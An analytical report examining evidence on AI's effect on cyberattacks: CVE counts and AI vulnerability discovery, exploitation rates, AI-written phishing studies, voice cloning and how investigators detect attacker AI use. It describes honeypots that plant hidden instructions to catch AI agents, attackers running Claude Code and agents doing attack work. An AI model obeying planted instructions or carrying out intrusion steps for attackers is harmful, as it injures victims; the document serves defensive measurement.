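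As a hypothetical example, if it costs $5,000 to find a severe flaw, a company that raises its budget from $1 million to $3 million will find 600 instead of 200, with no improvement in the technology. Attackers would gain from a lower cost per flaw but not from the company's larger budget, and a count of CVEs doesn't measure the cost per flaw.

There is some evidence that older models were already capable. The startup AISLE says that small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognizing a known flaw is easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before trying Mythos Preview. The new model found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives.

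Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget is uncertain. If so, CVE counts are a poor measure of its effect on attackers, because they track flaws found rather than exploits written.

However, Glasswing's budget can't explain the whole surge. Garrity's *The First CVE Wave* (2026) reports that by May the CVEs issued by GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, were up 476 percent on the year before. According to GitHub, no reporter accounted for more than about 3 percent of the volume, and no project for more than about 7 percent. That looks more like many people using tools that anyone can get than one well-funded program.

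### What the records say about the finders

The most thorough study of the surge is the review by Lbath and colleagues. They extracted the issuer, type of weakness, severity and named finders from each of the 304,028 records published since 2018 in the public CVE list, as it stood on October 31, 2026. They classed a record as AI-found if its credits, or a list from an AI lab or vendor, named an AI system or its operator. They found about 2,600 such records and compared them with others from the same issuers to judge whether AI-found flaws were unusual.

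The list gained 89,749 records in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records listed an AI finder, up from 268 in 2025, so documented AI finds account for about 4 percent of the increase. The true share is surely larger, since most records don't list a tool. When VulnCheck searched the catalogue for "Anthropic" in April, it found 75 records. Of these, 40 were for flaws credited to Anthropic or its collaborators, and 35 were for flaws in Anthropic's own tools and related software. Only one was explicitly tied to Glasswing. Numbering authorities choose how to fill in the credits, and flaws still awaiting a fix don't appear in the catalogue.

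The pattern of the increase is a better clue than the credits. The number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose by a factor of 2.8. In earlier years since 2019, it had never grown by more than a factor of 1.3. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programs, rose only by a factor of 1.6. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI so far.

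Severe bugs at least ten years old also surfaced 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. This is consistent with AI finding bugs that earlier methods missed, but outside the Linux kernel, the bug's age is known for only 2 to 3 percent of records.

The rise in severity is harder to explain. The share of records with a high or critical severity score rose from 46 percent in 2025 to 56 percent in July to October 2026, and the rise remains when the same issuers are compared across both periods. But AI-credited records were about as severe as other records from the same issuers. According to Kovacs (2026), Google found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely to allow remote code execution, which means running commands on somebody else's machine. Both results can be right, because different types of flaws can have the same severity score.

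The most interesting result for offense is the rise in people and groups credited with finding flaws, many for the first time. The 2026 records list 10,326 distinct finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70 percent of the credits went to people or groups that no earlier record had named. That share had been falling for years, to 51 percent in 2025. If AI lets newcomers find vulnerabilities, some criminals can presumably use it to find them too. But the data cover only people who report what they find, and criminals may differ from them. Only 43 percent of the records name any finder, and a new name may belong to an experienced finder who has changed employers.

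### Exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure

Garrity found that CVE publication rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 over the previous half-year, while additions to VulnCheck's KEV catalogue rose 10 percent. The KEV-to-CVE ratio (new KEVs divided by CVEs published in the same period) fell to 1.4 percent. It had peaked at 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023.

This ratio can fall even as attackers exploit more vulnerabilities, because the denominator includes flaws that defenders find and attackers ignore. Epoch AI's totals give about 14,700 CVEs for the second half of 2023, and 2.7 percent of that is about 400 KEVs. The first half of 2026 had 495 KEVs, about a quarter more, although the ratio had halved.

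Exploitation also lags behind disclosure, so a flaw published in June that attackers start exploiting in November lowers the ratio for the first half of the year and raises it for the second.

KEV counts exploited vulnerabilities, not attacks, so the count doesn't change if a gang uses AI to break into ten times as many companies through one flaw already on the list.

Changes in CVE numbering also affect the numerator. The number of exploited CVEs jumped from 2024 onward, and Garrity links the jump to Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, three companies that track flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress and had begun to assign CVE numbers on a larger scale. Attackers may have been exploiting similar add-ons before, but a flaw without a CVE number could not count as an exploited CVE. Content management systems, the category that includes WordPress, made up a third of the KEVs in the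 first half of 2026. VulnCheck also assigns CVE numbers and had issued 34 of the 495 CVEs itself.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's count is less reassuring. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Greig, the group counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Monthly disclosures rose by 79 percent over the same comparison on Epoch AI's totals, so exploitation on Google's count rose almost as fast as disclosures.

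Google's set is much smaller than VulnCheck's and leaves out older vulnerabilities that attackers used for the first time this year. It also includes July and August, when disclosures were growing fastest. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. To explain the rise, Google's researchers write only that it is "possible" that AI makes it easier for attackers to turn patches and published details into exploits. More new flaws in widely used products could produce the same rise even if attackers did not use AI.

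Other late-summer figures are less alarming. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 73 high-impact vulnerabilities that organizations should fix first, 14 percent fewer than in July, even though total CVEs rose by 26 percent. Attackers had already exploited two of the 622 flaws in Microsoft's July update when it came out. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) reports one out of 418 for August. Both Microsoft counts are from the day of release, so they exclude anything attackers did with the patches afterward.

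### Do attackers use the flaws that AI finds?

Garrity also tested whether AI-found vulnerabilities are especially dangerous. He merged his list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and looked up each entry in the KEV catalogue. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities, or 1.3 percent (95 percent interval roughly 0.8 to 2.2 percent). He concludes that this closely matches the rate for vulnerabilities in general.

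The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the general rate of 1.4 percent includes old vulnerabilities that attackers first used in 2026, while CyberScoop dates the AI finds to the first half of the year. Of the 35,000 CVEs published in that half-year, about 200 (0.6 percent) reached KEV status within 31 days. Later attacks will have added some, so the fair comparison is with a rate between 0.6 and 1.4 percent. Attackers may therefore have used AI-found flaws somewhat more often than other new ones, but 14 cases are too few to be sure. CyberScoop adds that the big AI bug-hunting programs started only in April and May, which left attackers little time to use the flaws those programs found.

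Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Glasswing. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVEs, and one of those to a real attack. That is 0.8 percent of the CVEs, but with only one case the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 4.4 percent. Garrity sees the small number of CVEs as a sign that the program was overhyped. Lbath and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, reporting that independent firms confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 findings they assessed. If those were typical, most of the findings without a traced CVE are real flaws that nobody has published yet.

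This evidence bears on whether attackers use flaws that AI helped researchers find, not on whether attackers use AI. If every criminal had used AI to write exploits since January, but only for flaws that humans had found, the exploited share of AI-found flaws would be zero, although the uplift might be enormous. If no criminal used AI, and they chose among published CVEs without caring who had found them, the share would match the general rate, which is roughly what Garrity observed.

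Individual cases have the same ambiguity. An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software by itself. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. The researcher Naveen Sunkavally described his work finding a flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ as "80% Claude", and attackers later exploited that flaw too. In both cases defenders used AI to find the flaw, and the attackers could have written their exploits without AI.

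If an attacker used AI to find a zero-day and exploited it in secret, the CVE catalogue would show almost no sign of the AI's role. The CVE would appear only when somebody noticed the attack, and the credit would go to whoever noticed, so the flaw would look like an ordinary human find.

### Findings that nobody has fixed

More disclosure could still lead to more attacks, even if attackers gained nothing from AI, because organizations are slow to install fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully remediated only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. If administrators can install only so many patches a month, a fourfold increase in CVEs leaves more vulnerabilities unpatched, or at least makes it harder to pick out the ones that matter.

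Software makers don't seem to have become slower at fixing reported flaws so far. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that passes researchers' reports to vendors, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. But most flaws reported in bulk to outside maintainers remained unfixed. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 5 percent (165) of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic sent them directly and 25 percent of the 1,871 that a security firm reviewed first. Google's Big Sleep, which sends a small number of selected reports, had 82 of 87 fixed. The method of reporting may not fully explain the difference, because these programs cover different software and many of Anthropic's reports were probably newer.

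An unfixed flaw matters more if an attacker is likely to find it independently. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that the chance of someone else rediscovering a privately held zero-day is about 5.7 percent a year. At that rate, a backlog of unfixed findings is a modest risk, and fixing them takes little away from attackers. But if attackers and defenders now run similar models on the same code, they will probably find the same flaws more often, which makes the backlog riskier and fixing it more useful.

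If attacks increased only because patching was slow, that would not be AI uplift, but it would look the same in the KEV catalogue.

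## Can AI-written phishing be recognised and its effect measured?

Many attackers can get in by persuading someone to give them access, without needing a software flaw. Phishing involves a lot of writing, so it was one of the first crimes people expected language models to change. Researchers can now roughly estimate how much malicious email AI writes, but it is much harder to measure how this use of AI has affected victims.

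The share of malicious messages that AI writes, their quality and the harm they do are separate quantities. Suppose a gang sends a million emails a month and defrauds 1,000 people. It then has a chatbot write half of the emails from the same templates, because that is cheaper than paying a writer. The AI share rises from zero to 50 percent, but if the gang sends the same number of emails and they are no more convincing, there are still 1,000 victims. Even if the emails get better, the number of victims may stay the same because filters improve too.

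AI could also do a lot of harm while writing only a tiny share of phishing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that spear phishing, which is tailored to each recipient, makes up 0.1 percent of phishing emails but is linked to 66 percent of data breaches. If AI wrote only spear-phishing emails, its share of all phishing would be at most 0.1 percent.

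### Estimating the AI share in bulk

A detector that is often wrong about single emails can still give a good estimate for a large number of them, provided its error rates are known. Humans almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out, so anything the detector flags in that older mail is a false positive. To find the detection rate, researchers run the detector on emails that they have had language models write. The flagged share of newer mail is then a mixture of correct detections and false positives, which gives

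*AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)*

If the detector catches 80 percent of AI-written mail, wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written mail, and flags 30 percent of this month's mail overall, the estimated AI-written share is (0.30 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 33 percent.

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago calibrated their detectors on older mail in this way. Their data were unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025, provided by Barracuda, an email security company. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI was generating 51 percent of spam by April 2025, but only 14 percent of business email compromise (BEC), a fraud in which the attacker poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to obtain money or data.

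The method's weak point is that both error rates can change after calibration. If attackers start running their AI-written text through a paraphrasing tool, the detection rate might fall from 80 to 50 percent. In the example above, the detector would then flag 20 percent of the mail, and an analyst who still assumed the old rate would wrongly report that the AI share had dropped from 33 to 20 percent.

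The false positive rate can change too, because honest people and criminals alike now use editing tools that rewrite their sentences. This distorts estimates most where the AI share is low. If, with the same invented error rates, the true false positive rate had risen unnoticed from 5 to 8 percent, an estimate of 14 percent should have been about 10, while an estimate of 51 percent should have been 49.

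Translation makes AI-written phishing harder to define. A scammer who writes in Russian and translates the email with a chatbot may count as an AI user, but could have used an ordinary translation program a few years earlier. Splunk's *Old School vs. New School* reports that people were right only about half the time when they judged how an email had been translated. If recipients can't tell the difference, switching from a translation program to a chatbot raises the share of phishing counted as AI-written but probably doesn't add much harm.

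The Barracuda sample also consists of mail the company detected. Suppose AI writes half of all phishing, and filters catch 90 percent of the human-written half but only 80 percent of the AI-written half. AI would then account for 47 percent of the caught mail but 67 percent of the mail that gets through and can do harm.

Barracuda found that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency. Some of the AI-written emails were reworded copies of one another, apparently because attackers were testing which version got past filters and drew clicks. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails and have not changed their strategies.

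These estimates stop in April 2025. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is larger but covers content instead of authorship. It sorted 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 by theme, requested action and impersonated organization. It found that phishers routinely add invisible text to get past filters, so a text detector may judge words that no victim sees. Some emails have almost no body text because the lure is in an attached PDF. Fewer than 5 percent of the emails carried PDFs, but most of those PDFs were fake invoices of a single type, so a detector that reads only the body would do worst on that kind of fraud.

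AI authorship is also hard to detect in business email compromise (BEC). Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that 87 to 92 percent of first messages in BEC attacks each month were generic, along the lines of "Are you at your desk?" Messages that short don't contain enough text for any detector to tell whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Experiments on persuasion

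Experiments can measure the quality of the emails directly because the researchers decide who receives which email. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested 112 people with generic phishing emails, emails from the language model GPT, and emails that people designed with a set of persuasion rules called the V-Triad. A follow-up, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), recruited 101 people around universities. An AI tool searched the web for information on each target, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. Czybik and colleagues tested the 7,741 employees of a German university, using small open models that an attacker could run privately.

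| Click rates | People | Generic email | AI email | Human expert's email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 4% | 10% | 24% |

AI caught up with the human experts between Heiding's two studies, but the second had only about 25 people in each group, so the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between the human and AI emails is roughly 28 percentage points. The emails also differed in more than authorship. The AI emails drew on each person's projects and interests, while the human expert knew only roughly where people worked or studied. The generic email was spam from the researchers' own inboxes, which they had toned down until mail programs accepted it.

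The uplift in these results depends on what the attacker would have done without AI. AI raised the click rate from 12 to 54 percent for an attacker who would have sent the spam. An attacker who would have hired the expert saved time and money but got no higher click rate.

People now often credit the 54 percent figure to Microsoft. In a summary of its 2025 Digital Defense Report, Microsoft gives 54 percent as the click-through rate for AI-automated phishing emails and calls it "a 4.5× increase", which matches Heiding's 54 and 12 percent exactly. The full report (Microsoft, 2025) cites an earlier version of Heiding's study for a related claim, that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. So the click rate very probably comes from Heiding's 101 volunteers and not from attacks on Microsoft's customers. Microsoft (2026) later wrote of a "450% increase", but going from 12 to 54 percent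 is an increase of 350 percent.

Czybik and colleagues tested the effects of fluency and personalization separately. The AI-written version of their generic emails drew clicks from 3.7 percent of recipients and the human-written version from 4.1 percent, so AI-written text alone made no noticeable difference. Personalized AI emails drew clicks from 10 percent and cost about 3 cents each. A senior researcher's emails reached 24 percent but took seven minutes each, or nearly 12 hours for 100 emails.

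In the study by Czybik and colleagues, personalizing phishing emails raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7 among staff with public information. They conclude that personalization almost triples the click rate, but that overstates the gain because most of the people who got generic emails were staff about whom the web search had found nothing, and these staff clicked less often in general. The factor of 1.7 comes from comparing personalized emails with the generic emails sent to about 600 staff who did have public information, roughly 6 percent of whom clicked. For the third of targets with the most public information, personalization hardly helped (6.3 percent clicked, against 5 to 6 percent for generic emails). Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details.

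None of these click rates carries over to real attacks. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails", so a message from a stranger was no surprise, and they had told the researchers their university and field, which helped the AI tool find them. The German employees had not consented individually, which makes them more like real targets. But the university had warned them that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful, and had set its spam filter to let the emails through.

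A click is also only an early step in an attack. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports a field test at a large university in which AI-written and human-written internal phishing worked about equally well. In one set of 684 people who were sent AI-written emails, 452 opened them, 87 clicked the link and 35 entered data. A criminal would still have had to get past any further login checks and turn the access into money.

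### What investigators find

Email phishing was the way in for 22 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022 and, as Kutscher reports, for only 6 percent in 2025. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, reached 11 percent and became the second most common way in, after exploits at 32 percent. One might instead expect email phishing to start more break-ins if AI had made it much more effective.

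Those shares can fall while the number of attacks rises. If Mandiant's figures described all intrusions, email phishing would have caused 220 of 1,000 intrusions in 2022 and 240 of 4,000 in 2025, taking those totals as an example. The figures actually cover only the cases that Mandiant's clients asked it to investigate, so they leave out people such as a pensioner who loses savings to a phishing email.

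The way investigators classify cases can also lower the share. Mandiant recorded the entry point as a "prior compromise" in 10 percent of the 2025 cases, and in 30 percent of those involving ransomware, meaning that someone else had already broken in. Some of those earlier break-ins may have begun with an email. Other attacks use both email and voice. Park and colleagues found that the proportion of invoice-themed phishing emails asking the victim to phone or otherwise make contact outside the link rose from 6.7 percent in 2015 to 46.9 percent in 2025. An investigator could reasonably file such a case under either email or voice.

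Even if email phishing has declined as a way in, the decline could well have causes other than AI. Kutscher credits better automated controls, such as filters. Stronger login checks would explain both the decline and attackers' growing use of the telephone, because a stolen password is less useful when logging in also requires a code or a hardware key. The attacker then has to talk someone into approving the login or persuade the company's help desk to reset the login. Email phishing's share could therefore have fallen even if AI made the emails more persuasive throughout this period.

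Counts of phishing emails avoid the problem with shares, but many things besides AI affect them. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). BEC attacks jumped 121 percent in April, to nearly 9 million, then fell back to their usual level in May. Microsoft attributes the jump to a few very large campaigns. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and an analyst looking for an effect of the new model could easily have attributed the jump to it.

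Police and industry action also affects phishing counts. In March 2026, Microsoft and its partners disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented phishing tools to criminals. Emails linked to it fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June. Microsoft describes this as a 92 percent drop since the operation began, but its monthly percentages imply that the volume had already fallen to about 9 million by February. Microsoft suggests that an earlier action against another service, RedVDS, may explain some of that earlier decline.

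The definition of an attack matters even more. Microsoft also wrote in 2026 that Tycoon2FA accounted for about 62 percent of phishing attempts at its peak. Tens of millions of emails a month cannot be 62 percent of a total of more than 2 billion, so the two figures must count different things.

### Voice cloning

Phone attacks are growing. Microsoft reports that weekly malicious call attempts on Teams, its workplace chat and calling service, had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026. It also reports that a growing share of these calls go unanswered or end quickly, so successful calls may have grown more slowly than attempts.

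There is much less evidence that the callers use cloned voices. On Teams, most of them pose as technical support, and Microsoft has seen almost no impersonation of executives there in recent months. A cloned voice is useful when the victim knows the voice being imitated. An employee who has never spoken to the help desk has no voice to compare the caller's with, and a help desk at a large company rarely knows what the employee on the line should sound like. The calls that dominate the recent figures could therefore have grown this fast without cloning.

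Voice cloning would matter more in BEC, where the attacker often poses as the victim's boss. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, told TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that he feared impersonation would become much more effective once attackers widely adopt cheap voice models. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, lists deepfakes among the things AI makes possible, but the two incidents in its summary involve malware testing and stolen passwords.

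The method that works for email would be hard to apply to phone calls because most calls aren't recorded, whereas email systems keep copies of messages, including millions from before ChatGPT. Without a collection of older scam calls, researchers can't measure a detector's false positive rate. They have to rely on victims, who may believe they heard a voice clone when a human impersonator or a poor connection could have fooled them just as easily.

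### What could replace spelling mistakes

Bad spelling used to be a useful warning sign of phishing, and better spelling was briefly a useful sign that attackers were using AI. Both are now much less useful. Honest writers use the same tools, so fluent text doesn't distinguish an attacker from a colleague. Once nearly every phishing email is fluent, a better model can't noticeably raise the average fluency, even if it helps attackers in other ways.

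Targeting detail is one possible replacement. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) provides a baseline from 6,000 real phishing emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group. The researchers classed 3,937 of them as spear phishing and gave those a personalization score of 8.6 percent, compared with more than 90 percent for emails that a language model wrote from people's social media posts. If attackers were using AI to personalize emails on a large scale, the score for real emails should rise. Anyone tracking it would first need a consistent definition of spear phishing, because 66 percent of this sample was classed as spear phishing, while Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1 percent.

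Simple software can produce some personalization too. On June 1, 2026, one attacker sent BEC emails to more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organizations in less than three hours. Microsoft traced the messages to an ordinary script that filled in the name of each company's executive and wrote to shared addresses such as "payroll". Large scale and a correct executive name are therefore weak signs of AI. A reference to the recipient's current project would be a stronger sign, though a criminal could also find that in a stolen mailbox.

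A sudden rise in phishing in languages that few criminals speak well could be another sign of AI use. It would be harder to explain by criminals hiring more people, although translation programs were already good before ChatGPT. The Barracuda study could not have detected such a rise, because most of its recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken.

The most informative sign of AI use may be how attackers behave after someone replies. Business email compromise (BEC) depends on the conversation that follows the first message, and keeping up hundreds of believable conversations used to require a large staff. Collections of reported phishing emails mostly lack these conversations, because people report the first message without replying. Researchers could run decoy accounts that reply, and record how quickly each group answers, how many conversations it sustains at once, and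 whether it remembers what the decoy wrote a week earlier. A well-staffed scam center could get similar results without AI, so researchers would need records of the same groups from before they had AI.

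## How can anyone tell that AI was used in an attack?

Determining whether an attacker used AI is a separate task from identifying the attacker. Investigators can sometimes establish AI use beyond reasonable doubt in individual cases, usually because a model provider kept the logs, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often attackers use AI. The published percentages mix strong evidence with guesses, and several count something other than AI-assisted attacks.

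### From provider logs to boasts

The best evidence comes from the companies that run the models. A provider can read a user's requests and the model's answers, and if the user ran an agent, the logs also contain the agent's commands. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls these logs the clearest and most detailed source. But a provider sees only its own models, and it often can't see whether an attack worked. It also has to infer intent, because professional security testers make many of the same requests as criminals. Google reduces some of these problems by comparing the logs of its Gemini models with malware and other traces from real incidents.

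Investigators occasionally get into an attacker's server. Gambit Security, for example, recovered the instructions, permissions file and project directory that an attacker had set up for Claude Code. Check Point Research watched the servers on which someone was developing malware called VoidLink, and used the internal documents and code it found there to reconstruct how and when the developer used AI. Such material can show what people did as well as what the model did. But it comes from attackers who left their servers exposed, and they may be less careful than most.

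Some malware contacts a language model while it runs, so its code proves that AI was involved. LameHug, which the Russian state hacking group Fancy Bear used against Ukraine, used a model to help with reconnaissance and with collecting documents to steal. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found no meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication over traditional malware. The AI use is therefore certain in this case, but the uplift seems close to zero. The absence of such calls is only weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because malware that a model wrote in advance doesn't need to contact one when it runs.

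Much more often, the only evidence analysts have is the style of the code, such as comments that explain every line the way a chatbot does. Honest programmers also write code with chatbots now, and criminals copy it, so an attacker who pastes an AI-written function from a public website leaves the same traces as one who asked a chatbot for it. An attacker can also delete the comments.

Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use. An intruder who issues commands faster than anyone can type may be running an ordinary script, like the one that sent fraudulent emails to 67,000 people in under three hours. Speed is more informative when the intruder also adapts. If a command fails with an unusual error and a sensible alternative follows two seconds later, neither a fixed script nor a person at a keyboard explains it well. Investigators can sometimes distinguish human activity from AI activity within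 one intrusion. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack, investigated by the security company Bitdefender in 2026, in which some parts showed a human operator at work and others an AI agent running in a loop. It was the first such hybrid that the team had investigated.

An attacker's own claim to have used AI is the weakest evidence, because criminals who sell tools want customers to think the tools are advanced, and extortionists want to frighten their victims.

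### Decoys that test for an AI agent

Defenders can also set up a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, so anybody who logs in is probably an intruder. To identify AI agents, researchers hide an instruction in the text that the decoy sends back, such as to run a particular meaningless command. An ordinary script does not act on it. A person might follow it out of curiosity, but would need several seconds to read it and type. A language model may follow it almost at once, so a quick, correct response suggests an agent.

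Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, described an early deployment in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024). In about three months, its decoys recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts, of which the researchers flagged eight as potential AI agents. That is about one in a million, so a test with a false positive rate that low could have flagged all eight by mistake. The ratio also doesn't measure the share of attackers who used AI, because a single automated scanner can make many thousands of attempts.

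The result is also two years old and predates the agents that criminals now use, so its main value today is as a baseline for newer deployments. This kind of honeypot misses anyone who used AI only to prepare, as well as agents that recognize the hidden instruction and ignore it. If newer models get better at ignoring these instructions, the number of agents caught could fall while the number attacking rises. Researchers could correct for this by regularly running known agents against their own decoys and recording what share the decoys catch.

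### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The most detailed analysis of provider logs so far is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. These are the subset of accounts banned in that period that the researchers knew enough about to map onto MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. The mapping produced 13,873 observations.

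They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They added the three parts because multiplying them would give a zero to any case missing one part, such as that of someone who builds working malware with Claude but has no known victim.

Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 percent) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The finding that drew the most attention was that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s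 worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that use of AI for account discovery, a step attackers take once inside a network, rose by 8.9 percent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

A jump from 33 to 56 percent in a sample this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could plausibly be due to selection. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If investigators became better at following an account's activity into a victim's network, more accounts would have shown high-risk behavior even if attackers hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Their evidence is the rise in the medium-risk share, but that share could rise even if the number of attackers using AI fell.

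Only one of the score's three parts concerns what the model contributed, so the score also doesn't measure uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each part is worth up to 33 points. An expert gang that attacks a hospital and uses Claude only to tidy its code might get 30 for threat profile, 5 for the model's contribution and 30 for impact, or 65 in total. A beginner who needed Claude to write any malware at all, and hasn't deployed that malware yet, might get 5, 30 and 10, or 45 in total. The gang scores higher even though the beginner gained far more from AI.

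Guru and colleagues checked whether skill was driving the scores. When they removed technical sophistication from the formula, the accounts stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96. That answers one objection, but the logs still don't show what the 832 attackers would have done without Claude. Someone who asked for malware might otherwise have given up, written it over a weekend or bought it.

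The closest available comparison is in Anthropic's summary, where the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. If unskilled attackers used to manage only a few, AI has narrowed the gap. But the logs contain no earlier figure for similar attackers, and asking a model for help with a technique isn't the same as carrying it out against a defended network.

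### A ledger of published cases

Other evidence is scattered across company blogs, government notices and news stories. The public ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists reported attacks since 2023 where someone states or credibly suspects that the attacker used AI. The security writer Daniel Miessler created the ledger and introduced it in November 2026 in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*. It held 289 cases on November 17.

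| Year | Cases | Cases in which AI reportedly did attack work, alone or semi-autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

Of the 289 cases in the ledger, 146 are graded "confirmed", meaning that the model provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as logs or recovered prompts. Another 110 are "strong", meaning that a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected", including those that rest on an attacker's own claim. A case can be "confirmed" without a check by a second party. Across all three grades, 201 cases have a single independent publisher, 57 have two or more, and 31 are known only through an incident database.

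According to a warning on the site, these are counts of published reports, so they depend on who chose to publish and when. All five entries for February 2024 are cases of state-linked groups using ChatGPT, which OpenAI disclosed in a single announcement. That announcement supplied nearly a fifth of the year's cases. If OpenAI had not published it, the count for 2024 would have been 22, even though the attacks would have been the same.

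The early years are probably also the least complete, because Miessler built the site in the autumn of 2026 and had to rely on whatever reports of older cases were still easy to find. The five cases from 2023 all involve faked faces or voices, which may reflect what journalists found newsworthy as much as what criminals were doing. Most AI use must still be missing from the ledger. Anthropic alone had detailed evidence on 832 accounts in one year, nearly three times the ledger's total number of cases, though one operation can involve several accounts.

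The change in the type of case is more interesting than the total. AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself in 16 percent of the 2025 cases and 45 percent of the 2026 cases. If publishers had only become more willing to report any use of AI, cases where AI did some of the attack work and cases where it didn't would have grown at similar rates. Autonomous attacks make better news, so reporting may explain some of the shift. But capable agents also became widely available during this period, and attackers very likely started using them more.

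### What "AI-enabled" means in the headlines

Security companies publish much larger numbers. CrowdStrike reported an 89 percent increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025. Palmer's article presents this as a near doubling of AI-enabled attacks, but in CrowdStrike's phrase, "AI-enabled" describes the attacker. Suppose ten gangs each carry out 100 attacks a year, and analysts know that four of them use AI in 2024 and eight in 2025. Attacks by gangs known to use AI would double from 400 to 800, even though the total hasn't changed and many of the 800 may not have involved AI. The count would also double if all eight gangs had used AI in both years but analysts didn't learn about four of them until 2025.

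A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management is an extreme example of this kind of labeling. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83 percent, to "AI-enabled" groups. The paper's table lists eight such groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so it counted every attack by those groups as an AI attack. The figure therefore measures the eight groups' share of recorded ransomware attacks.

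The evidence that the groups used AI was also thin. For four of them, including LockBit, the largest, the table cites general advisories from CISA. For Akira, with 314 attacks, it cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". A prediction about 2025 can't show that Akira used AI in 2023 or 2024. Elsewhere the paper describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered.

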